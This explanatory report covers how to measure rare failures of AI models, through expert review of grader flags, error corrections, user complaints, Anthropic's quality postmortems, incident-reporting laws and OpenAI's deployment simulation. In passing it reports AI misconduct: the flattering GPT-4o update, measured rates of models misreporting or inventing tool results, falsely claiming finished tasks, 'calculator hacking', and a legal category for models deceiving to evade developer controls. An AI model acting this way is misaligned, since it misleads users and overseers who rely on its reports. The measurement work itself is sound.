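Only about 8% of the flags are real, but the experts now find one failure in every 12 conversations they review instead of one in every 10,000. To raise the share of true flags, the developer should first reduce false alarms. A grader that caught every failure would raise the share only to 9%, while one that wrongly flagged 0.01% of conversations instead of 0.1% would raise it to 47%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at Pinterest, which measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. Pinterest tunes its grader to produce few false positives, as long as it still catches enough violations. When the purpose is to find dangerous failures rather than measure a rate, accepting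 more false alarms may be worthwhile in order to miss fewer failures.

Experts also have to read some unflagged conversations, because the flagged ones don't include the failures that the grader missed. If experts read 1,000 unflagged conversations and find no failure, then by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or nearly 3,000 missed failures in the whole unflagged set. The grader caught 90, so its sensitivity could be as low as 3%. To show that the grader catches at least half of all failures, experts must rule out more than 90 misses among the 998,910 unflagged conversations, which requires reading about 33,000 without finding a failure. At two minutes each, that takes 1,100 hours. There is also a 28% chance that the sample will include at least one of the ten failures the grader actually missed, in which case the experts will need to read more.

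Expert reviewers can reduce their work by reading a larger share of the conversations that the grader rated somewhat suspicious. Dobi and colleagues give every item a nonzero chance of selection that rises with its risk score and number of views. They then weight each selected item by the inverse of that chance, as in importance sampling. In three policy areas, their samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples selected by views alone.

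In the health example, suppose eight of the ten missed failures are among the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest risk scores. If experts read 2,000 of these, they have an 83% chance of finding at least one failure, and each one they find counts as five. They also read 1,000 of the other 988,910 unflagged conversations. A failure there would count as 989, so finding just one could make the estimate far too high. Dobi and colleagues simulated the effect of such weights. Moderate selection by risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but selection that depended much more steeply on the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate selection did.

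The 1,000 low-scoring conversations are too few to reveal a failure as rare as 1 in 10,000. Reading them is still worthwhile because it would probably expose a grader that misses a whole category of common failures, as the coffee company's grader did.

A sample with extra suspicious cases can also mislead anyone who forgets to weight it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which an AI may weaken a user's own judgement, deliberately included many cases that a classifier had predicted to be severe. Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same severity rating as a human reader in 74% of 350 judgements. Such sampling is a sensible way to check severe cases, but the unweighted agreement rate does not apply to ordinary traffic. The 350 judgements also came from only 50 conversations.

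### Correcting for the grader's errors

When experts cannot read every flag, an evaluator may try to calculate the true failure rate from the share of conversations flagged. If π is the true rate, the flagged rate is

flagged rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

The first part is the true flags and the second the false ones. Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two researchers published in 1978 for medical screening and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for AI graders:

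true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the flagged rate is 0.10899%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, the formula gives (0.0010899 − 0.001)/0.899, or exactly 1 in 10,000. The next table shows how this result changes if the true specificity is slightly different.

| Specificity | Estimated failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|
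| 99.92% | 3.2 |
| 99.91% | 2.1 |
| 99.90% | 1.0 |
| 99.89% | −0.1 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the grader's specificity doubles the estimated failure rate or pushes it below zero, which is impossible for a rate. To measure specificity to within that margin, with 95% confidence, experts would have to check the grader's verdicts on about 380,000 harmless conversations. They could measure the failure rate directly, about as precisely, by checking a random sample of 38,000 conversations, so the correction isn't worth using when failures are this rare.

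Having experts read all 1,090 flags is much better. They discard the false ones, and the evaluator divides the 90 confirmed failures by the grader's sensitivity, 90%, to estimate 100 failures in a million. This calculation does not use specificity, and errors in sensitivity affect it fairly little. If the grader caught 80% of failures instead of 90%, the estimate would be about 110 in a million instead of 100.

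The correction is more useful for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and correctly rejected 91 of the other 94. If such a grader flagged 10% of a large set as similar, the corrected estimate would be 8.1%. But a specificity based on 94 pairs is uncertain, and that uncertainty alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The study includes this uncertainty in its confidence intervals, as anyone who uses the correction should. When the grader flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the study sets the estimate to zero. This means only that false alarms could account for all the flags.

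Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. Below that level, false alarms make little difference. The correction becomes unstable when the false-positive rate is close to the measured rate, as in the health example. It fails completely when a grader flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula then returns zero or less, no matter how many defects the reviewers have found.

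Finally, the formula assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in the calibration set and in the data being corrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that evaluators can reuse one calibration for several models only if the grader makes the same kinds of errors on all of them. A new model that fails more subtly than its predecessor will probably break that assumption, and its corrected failure rate will then be too low.

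### How far experts agree

The calculations so far treat the expert's verdict as correct. Experts often disagree, however, and the percentage of cases on which they agree can make the problem look smaller than it is. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently look for defects in 80 conversations. They agreed on 72, or 90%. But one had flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, and two people who flagged that many at random would agree 74% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved:

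κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With observed agreement of 0.90 and chance agreement of 0.74, κ is (0.90 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.61. When failures are rare, it also helps to look only at the cases that at least one reviewer flagged. Both reviewers flagged only 8 of 16 such conversations, and in 7 of the other 8, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

More than 170 clinicians contributed to OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists from this group reviewed over 1,800 responses and agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI calls this fair reliability but gives no figure corrected for chance. At 74% agreement, κ, which makes that correction, would be 0.48 if clinicians judged half of the responses undesirable, but 0.19 if they judged only a fifth undesirable. The clinicians also found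 39 to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. Disagreement about what counts as desirable doesn't necessarily undermine that comparison, since a strict reviewer and a lenient one can both see an improvement. The disagreement matters much more for a claim that a given percentage of responses is safe.

Jafari and colleagues found worse agreement, even though their three psychiatrists had practised together for 90 minutes with a detailed rating guide. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. For a single rater, it ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, below the usual threshold of 0.40 for minimally acceptable reliability. Averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists raised the range to between 0.223 and 0.556.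 According to the abstract, disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm. In the results, however, it was marginally higher on answers that reinforce hallucinations, with suicide close behind, and lowest on attention-deficit disorder.

The answers varied little in quality, which probably lowered these correlations. The psychiatrists also applied different standards. The one who wanted an explicit reminder about AI gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5 for boundaries. Another thought it enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases, and averaging those scores gives a 3, which matches neither opinion.

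More training is unlikely to settle such a difference, but asking a narrower question might. For example, any careful reader can check whether an answer says that it comes from an AI, and the operator can decide whether it should, ideally before the rating begins. Some judgements are hard to narrow in this way. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, two experts reached a κ of 0.80 on whether a response was soothing but only 0.40 on whether it endorsed what the user had said. For judgements like the second, an evaluator can report the failure rate under each expert's standard, so that readers see how much the result depends on the standard chosen.

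AI graders agree with one another more readily, which can give false confidence because a grader can repeat the same mistake consistently. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), four models that graded the same conversations had a reliability of 0.78, and each was even more consistent with itself. Yet one of them, GPT-4o, most often disagreed with clinicians by reporting high potential for harm where they saw best practice.

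### Rare failures and narrow instructions

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the scans in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a single session, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. The two settings differed in other ways, but *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment with a similar pattern. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

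The share of failures that a reviewer recognises, s in the earlier formula, therefore depends on how common failures are. An evaluator who measures it with a practice set in which half the conversations contain failures will probably overestimate it. Screening also helps, because if 8% of flagged conversations contain failures, the experts' conditions are much closer to those of the 10% experiment than the 1% one. The evidence comes from images, though, and the effect may be larger or smaller for text.

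Evaluators can also plant known failures among the conversations, then leave them out when they calculate the failure rate. Airport security systems similarly insert images of weapons into luggage scans. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls. Planting extra Ts, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the real ones. In a second experiment with two targets, the benefit depended on how often the planted target was the same kind as the real one. Planting missed heart attacks may therefore do little to help reviewers notice missed strokes.

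Planted cases can also reveal fatigue, since a reviewer who starts to miss them probably needs a break. Measuring one reviewer's performance takes many planted cases. Each radiologist in the mammogram study saw only about eight, and even with 50, a miss rate of 30% has a margin of error of 13 percentage points either way. Becker and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether adding a second reader, the more obvious safeguard, reduces these misses.

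Instructions can make even an alert reviewer miss a problem. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews research on people who overlook something unexpected because their attention is elsewhere. In the radiology studies, participants searched for a specified abnormality in images that also contained something else, such as a large breast mass or a cartoon gorilla. The review also cites evidence that radiologists who have noticed one abnormality are less likely to notice another. A clinician asked to check doses may likewise overlook that the patient is describing a stroke, and one who has found a wrong dose may stop looking for other problems.

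Reviewers can reduce the first problem by reading some conversations before they see the list of failures, as recommended earlier. To reduce the second, the form can ask reviewers to finish reading the conversation after their first finding and state whether they found anything else. Neither measure helps a reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge. Reading without the list is also slower and produces more findings that are hard to act on.

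### Vague findings

Experts often sense a problem before they can define it, and a vague impression carries little weight against good scores. Before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, some of its testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company overruled them (discussed further in the section on conflicting results).

Longpre proposes a standard form for reporting flaws that includes the details a company needs to reproduce a problem and decide how urgent it is. When an expert finds a single bad answer, evaluators can then rerun the same conversation many times. If 12 of 1,000 new answers fail, the elicitation probability is about 1.2%. If none fail, the probability for that conversation is probably below 0.3%, but the original answer was still a failure. A developer who dismisses every finding that doesn't recur on the second attempt will therefore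 exclude most rare failures.

An impression about tone needs a different test. In an invented example, two testers say that a new version of the health assistant flatters people. The evaluators show other clinicians 200 pairs of answers, one from each version in random order, and ask which is more flattering. If the clinicians choose the new version in 130 pairs, the testers were almost certainly right, since random choices would rarely favor it in more than about 115. This test works only if the testers can name what bothered them. If they can't, the evaluators can at least ask which conversations gave them the impression and have someone else read those.

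Some findings will be wrong, and a second reviewer can filter them out. In another batch of coffee orders, Zhang and colleagues' first reviewers raised 147 suspected problems. A second stage of review, meant to refute them, confirmed 85 and explicitly rejected 22. Confirmed findings are more credible, but a reviewer trying to refute findings may also reject a real failure that is hard to demonstrate.

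*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) criticises red teaming for being episodic, because a team may find a serious weakness in one version that nobody looks for in the next. It recommends turning findings into tests that developers can repeat. The pharmacist's discovery about herbal products could become 50 questions that mention a herb without calling it a medicine. The questions would show whether an update had fixed that failure, but if a developer trained the model on them, the assistant could pass the test while still ignoring herbs that weren't in the questions.

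## User reports

Users see all of a system's output, including answers from servers and software versions that no test has reached, while experts can read only a few thousand conversations. In the invented health example, user reports were the most likely of the four instruments to reveal the corrupted output, even though only one affected user in twenty complained. Twice between August 2025 and April 2026, real complaints led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to problems that its evaluations had missed or underrated. Each time, the company took weeks to work out what the complaints meant.

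### What each channel records

Someone who notices a failure can report it in several ways, and the developer learns something different from each.

| Channel | What it records | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, such as a thumbs-down | A verdict on one answer | The reason |
| Bug report | The user's description, often with the conversation | How many other users have the problem |
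| Public complaint | A description, sometimes with screenshots or logs | The software version and the full conversation |
| Flaw disclosure by an outside researcher | Steps that reproduce the failure | How often it happens in ordinary use |
| Incident database | Public accounts of harm, mostly from the news | Minor failures and the number of uses |
| Legally required report | The facts that the law asks for | Failures below the legal threshold |

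Ratings are plentiful because they take one click, but a thumbs-down may mean the answer was dangerous or merely slow. A thumbs-up can also mislead, since some users reward flattery (discussed further in the section on conflicting results). Incident databases contain far fewer reports. The crowdsourced AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*), which is probably fewer than the failures of a single busy product in a day.

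### August and September 2025: a fault in 0.8% of requests

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could read much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) puts the initial share at 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share began to rise, reaching 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

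About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If each message had carried an independent risk of 0.8%, a user would have had a 30% chance of encountering the fault after about 44 messages. But the risk was uneven, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted one another.

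Two more faults appeared in late August. One made the models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or write obvious syntax errors in code. The other came from a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's choices. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

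Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Engineers deployed a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

Anthropic normally checks its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and a release to a small group of users. The evaluations did not show the degradation that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users who watch the model work can see these mistakes even when a test that scores only the final result does not record them.

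The routing fault would also have been hard to detect with an ordinary test because it affected such a small share of requests. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 questions through the live system and the model normally gets 80% right. About eight questions reach the wrong servers. Even if the model fails all eight, its score drops by less than a percentage point, which is smaller than the score's standard error of about 1.3 points. Sending the whole test to each type of server separately would work much better, as it did for the corrupted output in the health example.

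Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis by keeping engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. The rules protect users by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. A bug report therefore helps engineers more than a complaint on social media.

Anthropic also lacked a clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but staff did not immediately link the two. The company has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and build better tools for investigating user feedback.

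### March and April 2026: three changes to one product

Six months later, users of Claude Code complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) attributes the complaints to three changes in the product. The underlying service that other companies use to access the models had no fault.

| Change | Period | What users noticed | What happened in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
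| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers | Tests showed slightly lower quality and much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | Reviews and tests missed a bug |
| New instruction to keep text short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | The original evaluations showed no decline |

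The second change contained the bug that an earlier section gave as an example of r = 0, because a test that opens a fresh session never triggers it. When a user returned after an hour's break, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save time and cost. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn of the session. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Anthropic believes the bug also explains complaints about usage limits running out too quickly, because the deletions forced the system to reprocess text that it would otherwise have stored.

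The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and trial use by Anthropic's staff. Even after learning of the complaints, staff had trouble reproducing the reported problems because two unrelated experiments interfered. One of these, a change to how the product displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

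The third change was an instruction to the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail, and to write even less between steps. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

Among many evaluations, the score on one may drop by 3% by chance, but this one dropped that much for two different models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A drop of that size is easy to miss. For example, if a model solves 70% of 500 tasks and a changed version solves 67% of 500 others, the difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the drop looks like ordinary variation.

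Anthropic had measured the loss of quality from the first change and judged it worth the shorter waits, so this was not a failure of detection. Users disagreed, but most of them kept the new default even after the company added notices and a selector to help them change it. Their complaints showed how much they minded the change, which the evaluations could not measure.

Some users also did their own analysis. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before editing it towards editing first. InfoQ notes that the symptoms match the causes Anthropic identified, but that Anthropic's account does not verify every claim in the audit. Such logs may not be typical of other people's work, but unlike an individual complaint, they allow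 a comparison over time.

### Why early reports look like noise

A hypothetical example shows why both investigations started slowly. An assistant handles 1 million requests a day and normally draws 200 complaints. Users report one in every 1,000 requests affected by a fault. If complaints arrive independently, the standard deviation of the daily count is the square root of 200, or about 14.

| Share of requests with the fault | Affected requests a day | Extra complaints a day | Compared with normal variation of 14 |
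|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8,000 | 8 | About half |
| 16% | 160,000 | 160 | About 11 times |

The smaller fault raises the average from 200 to 208, which is well inside the usual range. The larger fault is obvious on the first day, but by then it affects 160,000 requests a day.

Waiting helps a little. After n days, the smaller fault has produced 8n extra complaints, while the standard deviation of the total has grown only to 14√n, so the excess reaches two standard deviations after about 13 days. This assumes a constant background rate, but real complaints rise and fall with new releases, outages and popular posts. If the daily standard deviation were 40 instead of 14, it would take 100 days.

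A developer can do far better by sorting the complaints by server, if each one records which server produced the answer. The faulty servers handle 8,000 requests a day, which would normally draw an average of 1.6 complaints but draw 9.6 with the fault. Without the fault, ten or more complaints would occur on fewer than one day in 100,000, so the developer could notice the problem on the first day, even though the increase was not noticeable in the total.

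Sorting complaints can isolate a bug only if the record includes the relevant detail. Engineers could not have isolated the bug in idle sessions by sorting by server, because they would have needed the time since the user's previous message. A developer who sorts complaints in a hundred ways should set a strict threshold for treating a group as unusual, because some groups will look unusual by chance.

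Sorting reports by symptom also makes rare failures easier to notice. Users hardly ever complain about Thai characters in an English answer, so three such complaints in a day deserve attention, while three more complaints that the model "seems worse" do not stand out. This is a good reason to have users describe what happened on the report form.

### Why complaint counts mislead

Even a clear rise in complaints may come from heavier use rather than lower reliability. If complaints go from 200 to 300 a day while use grows by half, the failure rate has probably not changed. The developer can check this against its request logs, but outsiders often don't know the number of uses in which a failure could have occurred.

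Self-driving cars are an exception, because companies that test them in California must report the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database stayed almost flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles declined. They conclude that the number of incidents is explained by growth in driving, not worsening safety. The decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the data do not establish that the cars became safer.

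Most failures also go unreported. The best measurements come from medicine, where doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to regulators. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries, compared these voluntary reports with the reactions researchers found by actively looking. The median estimate of the unreported share was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

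If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report represents about 17 reactions. At 82%, it represents between five and six, and at 98%, it represents 50. An estimate of the true number of reactions based on a count of reports could therefore be too high or too low by a large factor.

Even serious harms often go unreported. The review found median under-reporting of 85% in 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes were reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. These figures don't apply directly to AI, where a report may take one click and the user may have no professional duty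 to make it, but they are a reason to doubt that users will reliably report the most important failures.

Publicity changes the reporting rate without changing the system. In the invented example, a popular post about the 0.8% fault might lead users to report one affected request in 100 instead of one in 1,000. Complaints about the fault would then rise from 8 a day to 80, and a developer who watched only the count would think the fault had become ten times as common. Publicity especially affects databases built from news reports. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post about deepfake fraud, and four days later a Guardian headline attributed the claim to a "study". Such coverage can prompt more stories, which become new entries.

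Some failures go unreported because nobody who could report them notices them. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who points out that a drop in quality is obvious in a live conversation but can stay hidden in an automated pipeline until several tasks later. The person harmed may also never see the conversation, as when a carer copies a wrong dose from an assistant into a patient's schedule. A user may even like the failure, as did the patients in the health example who were pleased to have their false beliefs confirmed.

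### What drug-safety methods can correct

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls a system for reporting adverse events a critical first step in weighing the benefits and costs of regulation. The term "adverse event" comes largely from medicine, where drug-safety researchers have worked with incomplete reports for decades. Several of their methods also apply to AI.

The simplest way to interpret the number of user reports is to divide it by a measure of use. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* compared 20,854 German reports with the size of the population and the number of prescriptions. The prescription data left out hospital use, medicines bought without a prescription and the roughly 10% of Germans outside the statutory insurance scheme. AI developers can measure use more easily because they can usually count every request.

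Researchers can also estimate how many cases go unreported by actively looking for them in a smaller group. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did this for two kinds of eye drops. It compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 daily doses used by patients whom a study actively followed.

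In a hypothetical example of the method, an assistant has a million conversations a month. Reviewers read 10,000 of them at random and find 20 failures, which suggests about 2,000 in the month. Users report 40, so the reporting rate is about 2%. If users report 60 the next month, the estimate rises to 3,000 failures. The estimate is rough because a count of 20 is compatible with anything from about 12 to 31, so the reporting rate could be between 1.3% and 3.3%.

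For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, reviewers would have to read 2 million conversations to find 20 cases, which is the work that user reports are meant to avoid. It takes less work to measure the reporting rate for a fault that the developer already understands. After a routing error, for example, the developer can look up which requests went to the wrong servers and count how many drew a complaint. The resulting rate applies best to later faults with similar symptoms.

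A third method, the proportional reporting ratio, can be used without knowing how much a product is used. It compares the share of one kind of complaint among all reports about a product with its share among reports about other products. Suppose that 40 of 400 reports about a new version of the assistant (10%) concern wrong doses, compared with 200 of 10,000 reports about older versions (2%). The ratio is 5. If publicity doubles complaints of every kind about the new version, the share is still 10% and the ratio is still 5.

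Publicity about wrong doses in particular does change the ratio. The ratio can also fall while a real problem remains. If 1,600 users complain that the new version is slow, wrong doses fall to 40 of 2,000 reports, or 2%, and the ratio drops to 1 although the assistant is no safer. A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but a ratio of 1 is weak evidence that there is no problem.

Analysts can also correct for reporting delays if the delays are stable. If 40% of incidents normally reach a database within a month, then 20 reports about this month suggest that 50 incidents occurred. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving cars, so a recent fall in reports about them may mean that some have not arrived yet.

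None of these methods can separate the effects of influences that change together. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* lists the severity of the reaction, how new the drug is, who reports, media attention and changes in the law, and says that nobody can determine how much each contributes to the number of reports. It gives the example of the European database, where reports rose after legal changes took effect in 2012. The increase seems to have come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting non-serious reactions.

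No method can correct a count of zero. If users never report a certain failure, multiplying the number of reports by 17 or 50 still gives zero, so another evaluation has to find the failure first.

Abraham and colleagues tested how well news-based reports reflect actual events by comparing monthly incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. The correlation was 0.12, and it was not statistically significant even when they shifted the series by up to six months to allow for delays. They then assigned each month a phase, such as rapid expansion, separately for each source. The phases matched in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance.

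The paper gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74, so its exact figures may be unreliable. The two sources also differ in coverage, because the state requires reports of minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. The weak correlation is good evidence that news stories are a poor measure of how often cars collide, but they may still be a reasonable record of the worst crashes.

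Abraham and colleagues propose that panels of experts interpret such data, as public health agencies do in an epidemic. In their demonstration, they used the database's reports to identify the main expansions of driverless testing in California. But they already knew the industry's history, so it is unclear how well a panel would do with an unfamiliar technology.

### Reports from outside researchers

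Researchers outside the company can often describe a flaw more precisely than an ordinary user, but may have nowhere to report it. Longpre said in April 2025 that someone who finds a flaw tends to keep quiet, email a single company or post it on social media. Other affected developers do not learn about the flaw from an email to one company, and attackers may learn about it from a public post before anyone has fixed it.

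Longpre and a group of experts from universities, industry and civil society want to bring practices that are already common in software security to AI. They propose the standard report form described in an earlier section and a way to pass each report to everyone who can help. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, may work on models from several companies, so the report should reach all of them and the firms that build products on those models. If someone has tampered with training data, the data's supplier needs to know too.

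They also want legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and payment for those who find them. Software companies already offer both for conventional security holes, and Longpre cites the $12 million that Google paid in one year. He acknowledges that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to offer rewards for some AI flaws, but most kinds of flaw had no such rewards at the time.

Such reports would be particularly useful for adding new failures to the table. Like expert probing, they would be a poor measure of how common each failure is, especially if rewards attract researchers to particular kinds of flaw. An evaluator would also have to check the usage logs to see how often real users do anything similar.

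### Reports that the law requires

By late 2026, developers of the most powerful models were also legally required to report incidents. The main US requirement in force was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

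The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- death or injury that results from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from someone altering or stealing them
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
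- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Neither of Anthropic's two cases would meet this definition. A health assistant's failure to detect one patient's heart attack probably wouldn't either, even if the patient died. Only the last category covers an event that has not yet harmed anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm. The broader definition is more useful for rare failures because near misses usually outnumber disasters and can reveal the same weakness earlier.

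Members of the public can also report incidents, through a portal run by Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Outsiders will learn little from either, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

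The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025). A Code of Practice explains how to comply. METR (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the code's signatories and gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

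Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises what the Code requires of its signatories. They must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until it is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The report must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. Signatories must also monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents. Reports from users and outsiders could help developers find failures that their own tests miss.

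From January 2027, according to Tam in *United States*, New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Bloomberg Government, *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*). In California, the governor published recommendations on 18 November 2026 that include wider incident reporting (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Until such changes become law, a hospital that buys a health assistant could set a lower reporting threshold in its contract, for example by requiring the developer to report any missed emergency within a day, whether or not the patient came to harm.

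## Replaying real conversations to forecast failure rates

A developer that keeps its users' conversations can test a new model before release by giving it the same messages and seeing how it answers, whereas user reports arrive only after a system has begun to fail. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers used it to forecast failure rates in ChatGPT and then compared the forecasts with the actual rates.

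The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet, using an automated audit.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for every kind, and count the failures. The share of answers that fail is the forecast.
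5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a patient once asked the health assistant whether she could take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The new version receives her conversation up to that question and writes its own answer, which she never sees. If 12 of 100,000 answers produced this way contain dangerous advice, the forecast failure rate is 12 per 100,000. The evaluators don't need to think of the ibuprofen question in advance, as they would if they were writing a closed-book test.

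### Four releases and 20 kinds of failure

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. A GPT-5 model graded every answer.

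The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the outcomes. They therefore couldn't fit the new forecasts to the results, but these forecasts came too late to inform the release decision.

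The table shows seven of the 20 rates, per 100,000 answers.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
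| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
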